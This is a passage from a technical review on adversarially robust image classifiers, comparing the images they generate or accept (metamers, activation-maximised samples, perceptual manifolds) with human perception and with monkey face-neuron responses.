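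According to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), networks that strongly resist adversarial changes generally have readable gradients, whether or not their resistance comes from adversarial training.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same idea to make new images. They raised a robust ResNet-50's score for a chosen class, without smoothing, jitter or an image generator, and obtained recognisable pictures for many of ImageNet's thousand classes. The classifier labelled only 45 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, so a classifier evidently doesn't need high accuracy to produce recognisable images.

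The search still used an image prior, through its starting image. For each class, the researchers calculated the average training photograph and how pixels vary together across the photographs, at a quarter of the full resolution, and drew a random starting image from the corresponding normal distribution. Unlike static, this image already had the colours and rough layout of its class. The search could then move a distance of at most 40, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Much of the overall arrangement may therefore come from the starting image, and the detail from the classifier.

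Santurkar and colleagues used two automatic scores, not human judges, to compare these images with those from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The Inception Score is higher when another network classifies the images with confidence. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259 and BigGAN's 233. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the images with real photographs in a network's features, and lower is better. On this measure, BigGAN did better, with 7.4 to the robust classifier's 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their images did well on the Inception Score partly because they are, in effect, adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too.

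Neither score checks whether a dog has one head. Adversarial training doesn't check this either, because adding a second muzzle is a large change, and the training only covers small ones. Repeated parts and incoherent bodies are therefore to be expected when the starting image provides no layout, though these studies don't measure how common they are. Some failures are easier to document. When the researchers erased part of a photograph and had the classifier fill the gap, the result was sometimes plausible but different from the original, and sometimes plainly wrong. A robust classifier trained only on horses and zebras apparently did associate "horse" with blue sky, and it failed to turn zebras into convincing horses. (This was a network trained with the cap on each separate number. Another, trained with the limit on total size, did better.)

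Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, worked with feature values instead of class scores. They took a source photograph and a target photograph and changed the source until its features in the second-to-last layer nearly matched the target's:

minimise over δ: ‖R(source + δ) − R(target)‖

where R(x) is the list of feature values for image x. In an ordinary network, the result had nearly the target's features but often still looked like the source. In a robust network it looked like the target, even when the search started from noise or when the target belonged to a class that the network had never trained on. (An image that nearly matches another's activations while being physically different is a model metamer.) If the changes had to stay small, the search could not get close to the target's features in the robust network,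 although it easily could in the ordinary one.

For this reason, distance from a class average can be a misleading measure of typicality, and several of the studies of photographs used it. In an ordinary network, the representation of an image that looks like a bus could probably be almost identical to the average for dogs. An image near that average is much more likely to look like a dog if the network is robust.

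Engstrom and colleagues also changed images to increase the activation of single features rather than class scores. The resulting images showed recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, which also appeared in the test photographs that activated those features most. But the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims about robust networks being aligned with people rested mostly on researchers looking at pictures, and that an in-depth study was still missing.

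### Changing which animal people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, carried out such a study with 119 people recruited online. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose which of nine categories described it best: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. Many of the images were photographs that the researchers had used ResNet-50 networks to alter, moving them away from the true category or towards a chosen one. The networks differed in whether, and how strongly, the researchers had trained them to be robust.

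The largest changes in the main comparison had a size of 30, ten times what the best robust network had trained against. Spread evenly, a change of this size would shift each number in the image by about 20 brightness levels, so the changes were often visible. They were small in that 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, and random changes of this size hardly affect what people see.

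With changes designed by the robust network, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the changes were designed to make the image look like a particular category, people chose that category 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Changes of the same size from the ordinary network had only a very weak effect on people's answers and did not move them towards the target category. Partly blending in a real photograph of the target category, up to the same size of change, did not move them towards it either, so the robust network's changes were evidently much more efficient than blending.

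Participants had no "none of these" option, which was also the main weakness of Zhou and Firestone's experiments. It matters less here because a participant shown an altered photograph of a frog could still choose "frog", and part of the frog remained in the picture. People nevertheless chose "dog" more often than all the other answers combined. Showing the images for as long as 0.8 seconds made little difference, so brief viewing doesn't explain the result.

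The weakness of forced choice does matter when the starting image contains no animal, because people can choose "crab" for a vaguely crab-like smear if the other eight options fit worse. People chose the target category 70 per cent of the time when the starting image was random noise, and 55 per cent when it was an arbitrary photograph from the internet. Yet Gaziv and colleagues report that, for some categories, the images made from noise were often unconvincing.

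One variation comes close to testing a prototype. The researchers took nine new animal categories, averaged the robust network's features over sixty photographs of each, and altered images to move their features towards one of these averages. People mostly reported the intended category, although less reliably than in the main experiment. The average of a category's features in a robust network therefore contains much of what makes an animal recognisable to people. However, the experiment doesn't measure typicality, because participants only said which category fitted best, and nobody asked them whether, for example, the altered frog was a *good* example of a dog.

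People were also harder to mislead than a second robust network of the same type, which had not been used to design the images. The changes had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often. Gaziv and colleagues conclude that robust training has closed most, but not all, of the gap between networks and people. They chose robust networks partly because these networks' features match recordings from monkey brains better than ordinary networks' features do. Their experiment used one network design and broad animal categories, which are easier to tell apart than, say, two breeds of terrier.

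### Recognisable images from a classifier that is not robust

If robust classifiers produce recognisable images, a classifier that produces recognisable images might also be robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed this as the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" in *Ensemble everything everywhere* and built a classifier to support it.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier receives several versions of an image at once. For the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have ten and a hundred classes, these versions are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels on a side. The program adds noise to each version, shifts it slightly and varies its contrast and colour, then enlarges them all to the same size and stacks them. They compare this to the small, constant movements of the human eye.

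The classifier also combines predictions from many of its layers, because when an altered image of a dog is labeled "car" by the last layer, earlier layers often still label it "dog". A rule named CrossMax rescales the predictions so that no single layer or class can dominate, then gives each class a middle score from across the layers instead of the average or highest one. An attacker therefore has to change the predictions of several layers at once.

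Changes that raised this classifier's score for a class tended to look like that class to people. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without adversarial training, the classifier was right on about 72 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 48 per cent of CIFAR-100 images under a standard set of attacks. The attacks could change each number in an image by up to 8 levels.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that most of this robustness was an illusion. The random noise and CrossMax made the gradient erratic, so the standard attacks failed to find damaging changes that did exist. The researchers replaced CrossMax with a plain average, averaged the gradient over many random versions of the input, and then tried the resulting images on the original classifier. Using the publicly released training code, accuracy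 under attack fell from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100. (An earlier version of their report gave wrong results because a bug allowed changes up to ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and these are the corrected figures.)

People could interpret some of the damaging changes, such as one that made a cat look more like a dog, but not others. Zhang and colleagues still describe the classifier's gradients as highly aligned with human perception, which makes the classifier a clear counterexample to the hypothesis. Following the gradient a long way can produce an image that looks like a cat, even though much smaller changes that mean nothing to people still change the classifier's answer. The same doubt applies to the pictures Fort and Whitaker made with CLIP using a similar stack of resolutions.

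Even the classifiers that withstand such checks make many mistakes under attack. *RobustBench* publicly ranks models using a fixed set of attacks, and invites stronger attacks tailored to particular models. *VanillaBench* (2026) tested a range of robust models and found accuracies under attack of 27 to 64 per cent on CIFAR-10, and 26 to 64 per cent on ImageNet, where the permitted change was half as large. Most of them were also less accurate on unaltered photographs than ordinary networks of the same design. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives a higher figure for CIFAR-10, 70.69 per cent, for a 2023 model that it still describes as state of the art. That model still misclassifies about three in ten of the tiny photographs when they are altered in ways people would hardly notice.

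### Human features or natural directions

Researchers disagree about why robust classifiers produce recognisable images. *MAGIC* (2022) mentions both main explanations. Engstrom and colleagues think that adversarial training makes a network learn higher-level features, more like those people use. Others conjecture that the training only keeps the gradient close to directions in which natural images vary.

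Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, developed the second explanation. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Photographs occupy only a thin surface in this space, since nearly all possible images look like static. Lengthening a dog's ears in a photograph moves the image along the surface, while adding static moves it off. Srinivas and colleagues call a network robust off the surface if its output changes little when an image moves off the surface, relative to how much it changes when the image moves in a random direction. They prove that, for very small movements, the ratio of these changes equals the squared length of the part of the gradient that points off the surface, divided by the squared length of the whole gradient.

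Take just two directions, one along the surface and one off it, and suppose that a network's dog score has a slope of 3 along the surface and 4 off it. The share that points off the surface is

4² / (3² + 4²) = 0.64

so a picture of the gradient would be mostly static. If training reduces the second slope to 0.5, the share falls to 0.25 / 9.25, or about 3 per cent, and the picture would mostly show natural variation. Yet the slope along the surface is still 3. The gradient has become readable although the network responds to photographs exactly as before.

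Robust training could have this effect even though it penalises sensitivity in every direction equally. The network needs to be sensitive along the surface to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. Sensitivity off the surface doesn't help it classify any photograph, so reducing that sensitivity does the least harm to accuracy. Ordinary training doesn't penalise it. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a robust classifier to steer an image generator, cites earlier work showing that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. The paper points out that this is harder with a robust classifier, because its training loss depends on the gradients. The static in an ordinary network's gradient is therefore poor evidence that its categories, as applied to photographs, differ from ours.

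Srinivas and colleagues tested the explanation on ResNet-18 networks with several kinds of robust training. As they strengthened the training, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same and the gradients became more natural. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less natural again. Gaziv and colleagues saw something similar with people. Their network trained at a size of 3 altered people's answers more efficiently than those trained at 1 or 10.

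The measurements are indirect. Srinivas and colleagues used another network to estimate the surface. To judge how natural a gradient was, they compared it with the directions in which an image generator would change the picture to make it more probable. They measured the similarity using AlexNet's features rather than human judgments. They also have no rigorous proof that robust training must lead to this behaviour.

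Their theory does explain the horse with the blue sky. It predicts that the gradient of an ideal classifier contains only natural variation that carries information about the label. The gradient therefore leaves out the sky if it is unrelated to the label. But if horses mostly stand under blue skies and zebras don't, the sky is as legitimate a clue as the stripes, and the gradient toward "horse" includes a bluer sky. The resulting change is natural, but it includes more than what people mean by a horse.

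Gaziv's experiment fits both explanations. People supplied the labels for ImageNet, so natural changes to a photograph that raise an accurate classifier's dog score should mostly make the photograph look more like a dog, even if the classifier doesn't share our features in any deeper sense. The explanations make different predictions about images that already look natural. Robust networks should classify such images as people do if they have human-like features, but may not if the training has only removed their sensitivity to static.

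*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested whether robust classifiers categorize images as people do, using controversial stimuli, which are images that two models classify differently. The researchers searched over the inputs to BigGAN, which kept the images fairly natural, to find stimuli for pairs of leading robust classifiers trained on ImageNet. They collected ten human judgments for each of 1,008 images. People classified the images consistently, but individual models mostly agreed with them no more often than chance.

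Choosing images this way made some disagreement with people inevitable, so the result doesn't measure how often robust classifiers and people agree about ordinary photographs. But people agreed with one another, and the generator produces hardly any static, so neither ambiguity nor static explains the disagreement. It favours the more modest explanation, that a robust classifier can turn an image of a frog into one that people clearly see as a dog, and still put the boundary between dogs and everything else in a different place than people do.

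## Inputs a network accepts that people cannot recognise

An altered frog image that people take for a dog is only one of the images in a robust classifier's dog category. To find out what else such categories contain, researchers have made images that a network can't distinguish from a given photograph and shown them to people. They have also tried to measure how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to a single class.

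### Matching a photograph's activations

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same colour, because each of the eye's three types of colour sensor responds equally to both. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to networks that recognise objects or speech. Each model metamer matches a photograph's activations at one chosen stage of a network.

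Networks have metamers because their stages discard information. Suppose a network receives three brightness values, and its first stage keeps only the sum of the first two and the value of the third. The inputs (0.2, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.9) both become (0.8, 0.9), so every later stage responds to them identically. If the second stage keeps only the larger of these two values, (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) becomes a metamer of them too. As long as information only flows forward, later stages can add metamers but cannot remove any.

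A classifier has to discard some information, since a cat is still a cat in dim light. A system is invariant to such a change if it responds in the same way despite it. ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 numbers in a picture to 2,048 feature values before it computes any class scores, so it must treat many different pictures alike. The comparison with people depends on which pictures it treats alike.

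To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded the activations A that a photograph produces at a chosen stage. They then took a grey image with faint random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ stands for the activations of the new image. The search took 24,000 steps and used no image prior, because a prior could make the result recognisable even if the network didn't need it to be.

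The search never reaches an exact match, so the researchers kept only images that passed two checks. On three measures, the activations of the image and the photograph had to match better than those of a million random pairs of training photographs. The network also had to give the image and the photograph the same label, out of sixteen everyday categories.

A metamer also gets nearly the same class score as its photograph. So if a photograph of a very typical retriever has a metamer that looks like static, the network scores the static as a very typical retriever too.

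### What people recognised

Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of sixteen categories such as bear, clock and truck. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked one of sixteen icons. In most of the experiments, each person saw each of the 400 pictures once, either as the original photograph or as a metamer from one stage of one network. The researchers ran twelve such experiments online, with about twenty people in each and 270 in total after exclusions. In an earlier laboratory version, people named about 89 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with the 6.25 per cent expected from guessing, and the online participants did at least as well.

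The first experiment used five standard networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. Metamers from the early stages looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Their accuracy fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. The networks still recognised these images as reliably as the photographs. People's wrong answers had no detectable pattern. If the late metamers of bears had looked even faintly like bears or dogs, people would probably have made some of the same mistakes.

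Five networks trained on larger collections, two of them versions of CLIP, gave similar results. So did four self-supervised networks, which learn without category labels by giving similar features to different crops of one picture. People recognised some of their middle-stage metamers more often than those of ordinary networks, but recognition of their final-stage metamers was again close to chance. Labels are therefore not the cause, or at least not the only one. Training networks on photographs repainted in the style of various paintings, which reduces their reliance on texture, also made no difference.

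Adversarial training made metamers much easier for people to recognise, and the improvement over the standard version was statistically significant for all five vision networks. Training with random alterations of the same size did not help. Metamers from the late layers of the adversarially trained networks were still less recognisable than photographs. Feather and colleagues also note that the scores are inflated because people chose from only sixteen options, which lets them beat chance even on badly distorted images.

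The researchers also added a smoothness penalty to the search for AlexNet's metamers, which made the metamers more recognisable, but not by as much as adversarial training did. A missing image prior therefore explains only part of the difference between people and the standard network.

A network's robustness to adversarial attacks is not a reliable guide to how recognisable its metamers are. Across 26 vision networks the rank correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks it was only 0.31, which could be chance. Two modified versions of AlexNet provide more direct evidence. They resisted attacks equally well, but people found the metamers of one much easier to recognise. That version smooths its activations before discarding some of them, while the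 other starts with fixed filters modelled on the brain's first visual area.

Training a network to resist adversarial examples doesn't guarantee that people will be able to recognise its metamers, because the two problems involve different errors. Adversarial examples work because the network responds to something that people ignore, while unrecognisable metamers arise because it doesn't respond to something that people need for recognition.

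### Metamers that other networks can't recognise

Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to all their other vision networks. The others generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, just as people did. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, the other networks' average accuracy strongly predicted how often people recognised the same images. The same was true of networks that recognise spoken words, and the rank correlation was at least 0.86 in both cases.

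The researchers conclude that much of what a network discards is specific to that network. This seems right, because other networks learned the same sixteen categories without classifying that static as a bear. But it doesn't follow that the other networks recognise images as people do, because the correlation combines early and late stages, and almost any observer finds a slightly altered photograph easier to recognise than static.

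People might have such peculiarities too. If researchers could make metamers for one person's brain, other people might see only noise in them. Feather and colleagues accept that nobody can currently test this, because making metamers requires access to the activations inside the system. Their main reply is that adversarial training and the smoothing in AlexNet greatly reduced the peculiarities, so a system can recognise objects without having so many. This makes people less likely to have them to the same degree, but it isn't direct evidence about people.

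If the peculiarities belong to individual networks, matching several networks at once should remove many of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by adjusting each image for ten steps to match one network, then ten steps for the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. A combination of four ordinary convolutional networks and a combination of three robust ones both produced late-stage metamers that the researchers could recognise. Other networks gave late-stage metamers the intended label 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with less than 20 per cent in most earlier experiments.

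Combining networks did not always help. Combining four ordinary vision transformers gave metamers that looked unnatural and were hard to recognise. Robust transformers gave natural-looking images, but other networks often mislabelled them. The study had no human participants. Lukas and colleagues tested recognition with other networks instead, because these had predicted human recognition so well in the earlier study, but that study used metamers of single networks. Metamers of a combination might differ from the original images in ways that most networks ignore and people don't, and other networks would then be poor substitutes for people.

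### Why passing the test is not enough

If a network discards only what people discard when they recognise objects, its metamers still contain everything people use, so people should give each metamer the same name as the original photograph. A metamer that people can't name therefore shows that the network has discarded something they need. Feather and colleagues asked people to name the images rather than to say whether the metamer and the photograph looked identical, because people can see many differences that don't matter for the category, such as the colour of the sofa a cat is sitting on.

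A network whose metamers people can recognise doesn't necessarily recognise things as people do. If a network passed on its input unchanged, its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself, so people would recognise every one, even though the network can't recognise anything. Passing the test therefore shows that a network doesn't discard too much information, but not that it discards enough.

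Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, look for mismatches of this second kind. They change a photograph in directions defined by a robust ResNet-50's features, and participants judge whether they can tell the changed image from the original. The program uses their answers to choose the next image, to find how far the photograph can change before people notice. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than to changes in its late ones. Kamao and colleagues take this to mean that the early stages match human vision less well.

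A network could easily produce both this result and the seemingly opposite one from Feather and colleagues, because the experiments measure different things. In the metamer experiments, the late stages did not register differences that were obvious to people, while in Kamao's, the early stages registered differences that people missed. Kamao and colleagues also measured whether people could tell two images apart, not whether they would put them in the same category.

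A network that fails the naming test can't be a complete description of how people recognise objects, but the brain could still use the same features along with others. Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain might discard less information than networks do. It could represent an object's identity and orientation separately, and use only its identity when naming it. They also note that many different functions fit the same training photographs, so it isn't surprising that networks agree on natural images and differ on images far from them. People and networks could therefore rank ordinary photographs of dogs in much the same order even if people can't recognise the networks' metamers.

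### Measuring everything a network accepts

A metamer is tied to one photograph. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the entire set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call its perceptual manifold. For class c, it contains every image x for which

p(c | x) > p₀

Every number in the image must lie between 0 and 1, and the threshold p₀ is usually 0.9. Since nobody can list all the members, the researchers collected samples using activation maximisation. They started each search from an image of random numbers between 0 and 1 and stopped as soon as the probability passed the threshold.

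They then estimated the number of dimensions in which the samples vary. The spread of any collection of points can be described by a list of variances, called eigenvalues, along perpendicular directions. If the eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on,

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Suppose there are three directions. If the eigenvalues are 4, 4 and 4, the ratio is 144/48 = 3, because the points vary equally in all three. If they are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation lies in one direction. If they are 12, 0 and 0, the ratio is exactly 1.

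Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Photographs of any one class had a participation ratio of about 10, while the images accepted by a standard network had a ratio of about 3,060. A second measure, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the accepted images. On ImageNet, the images accepted by a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

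Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential. They reason that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network must confidently accept exponentially many images that people would reject. They think the mismatch also explains adversarial examples, because a set of accepted images that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image.

They illustrate the second claim with a simple model. Two random images differ by an average squared amount of 1/6 per number, which adds up to 512 over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture. If the accepted set is an ellipsoid with few dimensions, a random image lies at a squared distance of about 500 from it. If the ellipsoid extends in all 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance drops to about 50. That is still far more than the squared change of about 3 allowed by the usual limit on attacks, 8 of 256 brightness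 levels per number. The model shows why more dimensions should bring the set closer, but it doesn't reproduce the tiny changes that fool real networks.

### Bedrooms and gibberish

CLIP doesn't have fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as accepted if its match with a phrase was at least 0.6, where a perfect match is 1. For phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom", the accepted images they sampled looked like noise and had a participation ratio above 135,000, compared with about 20 for photographs.

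As a control, the researchers used the phrase "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The images CLIP accepted for it also looked like noise, and their participation ratio was about the same as for real phrases. Since this phrase names no category, the huge ratio for bedrooms has nothing to do with how varied bedrooms are, and we can learn little from it about CLIP's category of bedrooms.

The threshold of 0.6 adds to this doubt because it excludes practically every photograph of a bedroom. Salvatore and colleagues chose it to exclude images that match a phrase only vaguely, but they report that photographs typically score only about 0.3 for a simple phrase, and static about 0.25. CLIP normally classifies a picture by choosing the phrase that matches it best, however low the score, so a set without ordinary bedrooms is hardly what one would call CLIP's bedroom category. The noisy samples also do not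 show that all high-scoring images are noise, since Fort and Whitaker obtained recognisable pictures from CLIP with a different search.

### Eighteen networks

If a large accepted set makes a network easy to fool, more robust networks should have smaller sets. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the participation ratio fell as accuracy under attack rose. Averaged over the ten classes, the ratio was still about 250 for the most robust networks, about 25 times the figure for photographs. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

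The samples from most networks and classes looked like noise. In a few classes with low participation ratios, the researchers could recognise the animal. The table gives examples from three networks, each labelled by its accuracy under attack.

| Accuracy under attack (%) | Class | Participation ratio | Recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Frog | 3,016 | No |
| 43 | Dog | 1,397 | No |
| 60 | Dog | 307 | Yes |
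| 60 | Horse | 289 | Yes |
| 71 | Horse | 140 | Yes |
| 71 | Dog | 133 | Yes |
| 71 | Deer | 80 | Yes |

Salvatore and colleagues describe these cases as sparks of alignment. A ratio of 307 is still thirty times too high, so the samples evidently don't need to be as uniform as photographs to look right. The evidence is also informal, because the researchers looked at the images themselves, knowing each one's class. They had no participants, who might have called the deer a horse or rejected it.

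### How the starting image affects the result

Salvatore and colleagues use only photographs to represent the images that people accept, and they don't discuss what this leaves out. People also recognise cats in line drawings, in silhouettes and in pictures covered with static. Feather and colleagues mention that people handle drawings and silhouettes better than networks do, so these are not marginal cases. One objection, which does not come from a published source, is that Salvatore and colleagues compare everything they can get a network to accept with only a small part of what people accept.

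Noisy pictures turn out to make less difference than one might think. Adding independent noise to every number in a picture raises all the eigenvalues by the same amount. If the photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and the total variance of the noise is r times theirs, the new ratio is

(1 + r)² / (1/10 + (2r + r²)/3,072)

With r = 1, when the noise is as strong as the pictures themselves, the ratio rises to only about 40. Drawings would add further variety, but it is hard to see how they could bring the human figure into the thousands. (Noise would have more effect on the measure based on nearest neighbours. If the collection contained enough noisy copies of each photograph, the nearest neighbours of a copy would be other copies, which differ in every direction.)

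The starting point of the search is a bigger problem. A million images of pure static, as many as the largest samples in the study, would have a participation ratio of about

3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063

Salvatore and colleagues measured about 3,060 for the standard network. The static they started the search with would have given practically the same number. The search hardly has to change the static before the network accepts it, so the samples keep nearly all of its variety.

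Suppose the search for "cat" starts from photographs of horses instead. A standard network will accept them as cats after changes that people barely notice. If these changes are random in direction and have 2 per cent of the variance of the photographs, the formula above gives a participation ratio of 10.4. The ratio for the same category in the same network would then be 3,060 or about 10, depending on where the search began. The ratio describes only the samples a particular search finds, which can be very unrepresentative of the full set of accepted inputs.

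Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs, using the truck class. They found that photographs lie slightly closer to the accepted set than static does, and that the two distances rise and fall together across networks. This supports their use of static to measure distance, but it doesn't answer the objection, because they report no participation ratio for the images the new search found.

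The accepted set also extends at least a little in all 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is, so it can't have fewer dimensions in one network than in another. This is because a network's probabilities change gradually, and an image comfortably above the threshold stays above it if any of its numbers changes slightly. The same is true of people, who still recognise a cat in a clear photograph after a slight change to any pixel. The sets for networks and people could still differ enormously in volume. Halving the sides of a cube in 3,072 dimensions, for example, divides its volume by 2 to the power of 3,072. The claim that networks accept exponentially more images than people may well be correct, but the gap between 3,060 and 10 doesn't establish it.

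The samples are better evidence than the ratio. The standard network assigns each of them to its class with at least 90 per cent probability, and the search finds them close to wherever in the static it starts. People would presumably accept hardly any of them as cats if they were free to answer "none of these". The network's category therefore includes a vast number of images that the human one doesn't, whatever dimension one assigns to either.

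The comparison of the 18 networks avoids part of the problem, because all the searches started from the same kind of static. A low ratio means that a search had to remove much of the static before the network accepted the image. Salvatore and colleagues report that networks with lower ratios lie further from random static, and they treat this as a successful prediction. But the method partly guarantees this result, because a search that barely changes the static ends close to it, with a ratio near 3,063.

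The threshold may exaggerate the trend as well. Standard networks often give photographs a probability of 95 per cent or more, while robust ones typically give them 60 to 70 per cent. A fixed threshold of 90 per cent is therefore harder for a robust network to reach, so the search probably has to move further from the static. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become fully robust until their accepted sets have as few dimensions as human categories. Their results are consistent with that conclusion, but they are equally consistent with adversarial training making networks reject static, which lowers the participation ratio as a consequence.

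## Images that best drive face cells in monkey brains

Monkeys recognise faces, and their inferior temporal cortex, a region late in the visual system, contains neurons that fire more for faces than for other objects. If the images that best excite these neurons don't look like faces, then the strange images that maximise a network's class score are weak evidence that its categories differ from ours.

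### Searching without a gradient

Following a gradient requires knowing every connection in the system, and nobody knows that for a brain. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) instead uses an evolutionary search called XDream, which needs only a score for each image, in this case how much a neuron fires. The images come from the generator that Nguyen and colleagues had used to make lifelike pictures of table lamps.

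1. Start with 40 lists of input numbers from which the generator produces random grey textures.
2. Show each picture for a tenth of a second to a monkey that is looking at a fixed point. Count the neuron's electrical pulses, or spikes, from 70 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appears, and subtract its background activity.
3. Keep the ten lists with the highest scores. Make 30 new ones by recombining lists, favouring the high-scoring ones, and changing some of the numbers at random.
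4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 250 generations. This takes one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey is willing to keep looking.

The search significantly changed the firing rate in 45 of 46 runs. In 25 runs, the strongest response to an evolved image differed significantly from the strongest response to a natural one, and the evolved image won in 24 of them. (Many of the electrodes picked up several neighbouring neurons at once, so "neuron" is sometimes a simplification.)

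Some of the images resembled things the neuron responded to in photographs. One neuron fired most for photographs of monkeys' faces and torsos. On different days, searches run with this neuron produced a brown shape topped by a rounder, pinkish patch with dark spots. Another search produced something like a member of the animal-care staff in a mask and gown. Others produced patterns that nobody could name.

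In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested the method on artificial networks, where they could compare evolved images with a huge number of photographs. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" class, the best of 1.4 million photographs scored 40.55 and the evolved image scored 72.42. Searches from different random starting points reached similar scores with visibly different images, so a successful search finds one of many strong images, and there may be no single best one.

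Ponce's group suggests that the evolved images may lie further along some direction than anything the animal normally sees, like the highest-scoring input in the two-class example.

### Six experiments on whether people see a face

Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, asked people what they saw in such images. To decide which neurons counted as face neurons, they took each neuron's average response to faces, F, and to other objects, N, both above its background activity, and calculated

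face selectivity = (F − N) / (F + N)

Neurons counted as face neurons if they scored above 0.5, which for positive responses means they fired more than three times as strongly for faces as for non-faces. The researchers used 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for neurons that scored below zero. The images evolved for face neurons excited face neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did.

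In the first experiment, people described each image in one word. For the face-neuron images, the most common word was "monkey", at 14 per cent of answers, and only 4 per cent were "face". For the images from other neurons, 3 per cent of answers were "monkey" and 2 per cent were "face". People mostly described photographs of faces as "woman", "man" or "girl", so the low figure for "face" is weaker evidence than it seems that the face-neuron images didn't look like faces.

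In the second experiment, people chose from five labels. When "face" was one of them, they chose it for 44 per cent of the face-neuron images, 27 per cent of the others and 97 per cent of face photographs. The third experiment avoided words, and people instead chose which of two photographs an evolved image resembled more. They chose a photograph of a face 68 per cent of the time for face-neuron images and 56 per cent for the others. But they chose dogs slightly more often than faces for both groups of images.

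In the last three experiments, people were asked directly about faces. They had to click on the mouth, say whether the image contained a face, and rate how face-like it was from 1 to 5. A click spread of zero in the table means that everyone clicked in the same place.

| Images | Spread of clicks | "Is there a face?" (% yes) | Face-likeness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face photographs | 0.9 | 94 | 4.9 |
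| Face photographs redrawn by the generator | 1.4 | 84 | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 2.2 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 2.5 | 11 | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other things | 2.6 | 5 | 1.2 |

The 5 per cent in the last row comes mostly from photographs of dogs, which have faces. Without those photographs it is 1 per cent. The drop from 44 per cent in the second experiment to 19 per cent here is probably because people could now answer no. The second experiment forced them to choose, a weakness it shared with Zhou and Firestone's experiments.

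People could recognise faces in the redrawn photographs, so the generator's style alone doesn't explain why they rarely saw a face in the evolved images. Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons respond to visual features that tend to occur in faces, and not to faces as a category.

On ordinary photographs, however, the neurons' firing matched people's face-likeness ratings fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.44 per neuron across 131 natural images. Even among photographs of other objects, the more selective a neuron was for faces, the more closely its firing tended to follow the ratings. But the evolved images produced strong responses despite low ratings. Similarly, AlexNet's class scores match human typicality reasonably well on photographs, though its optimised images often don't look like anything recognisable. This combination therefore isn't peculiar to artificial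 networks.

### One neuron is not a category

A face neuron is one of many cells that help a monkey recognise a face. Its closest counterpart in a network is a unit shortly before the output, whereas a class score combines all such units. The control therefore applies more directly to inner units than to classes. Bardon's group accepts that a population of neurons might represent faces as a category even if no single neuron does.

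Ponce's group also ran the search on the average response of up to 32 recording sites. This worked too, and in one monkey the images shared shapes with photographs labelled "macaque" and "fox terrier". But the researchers made that comparison using AlexNet's features rather than human judges, so we can't tell from it whether the images looked more like faces than those from single neurons.

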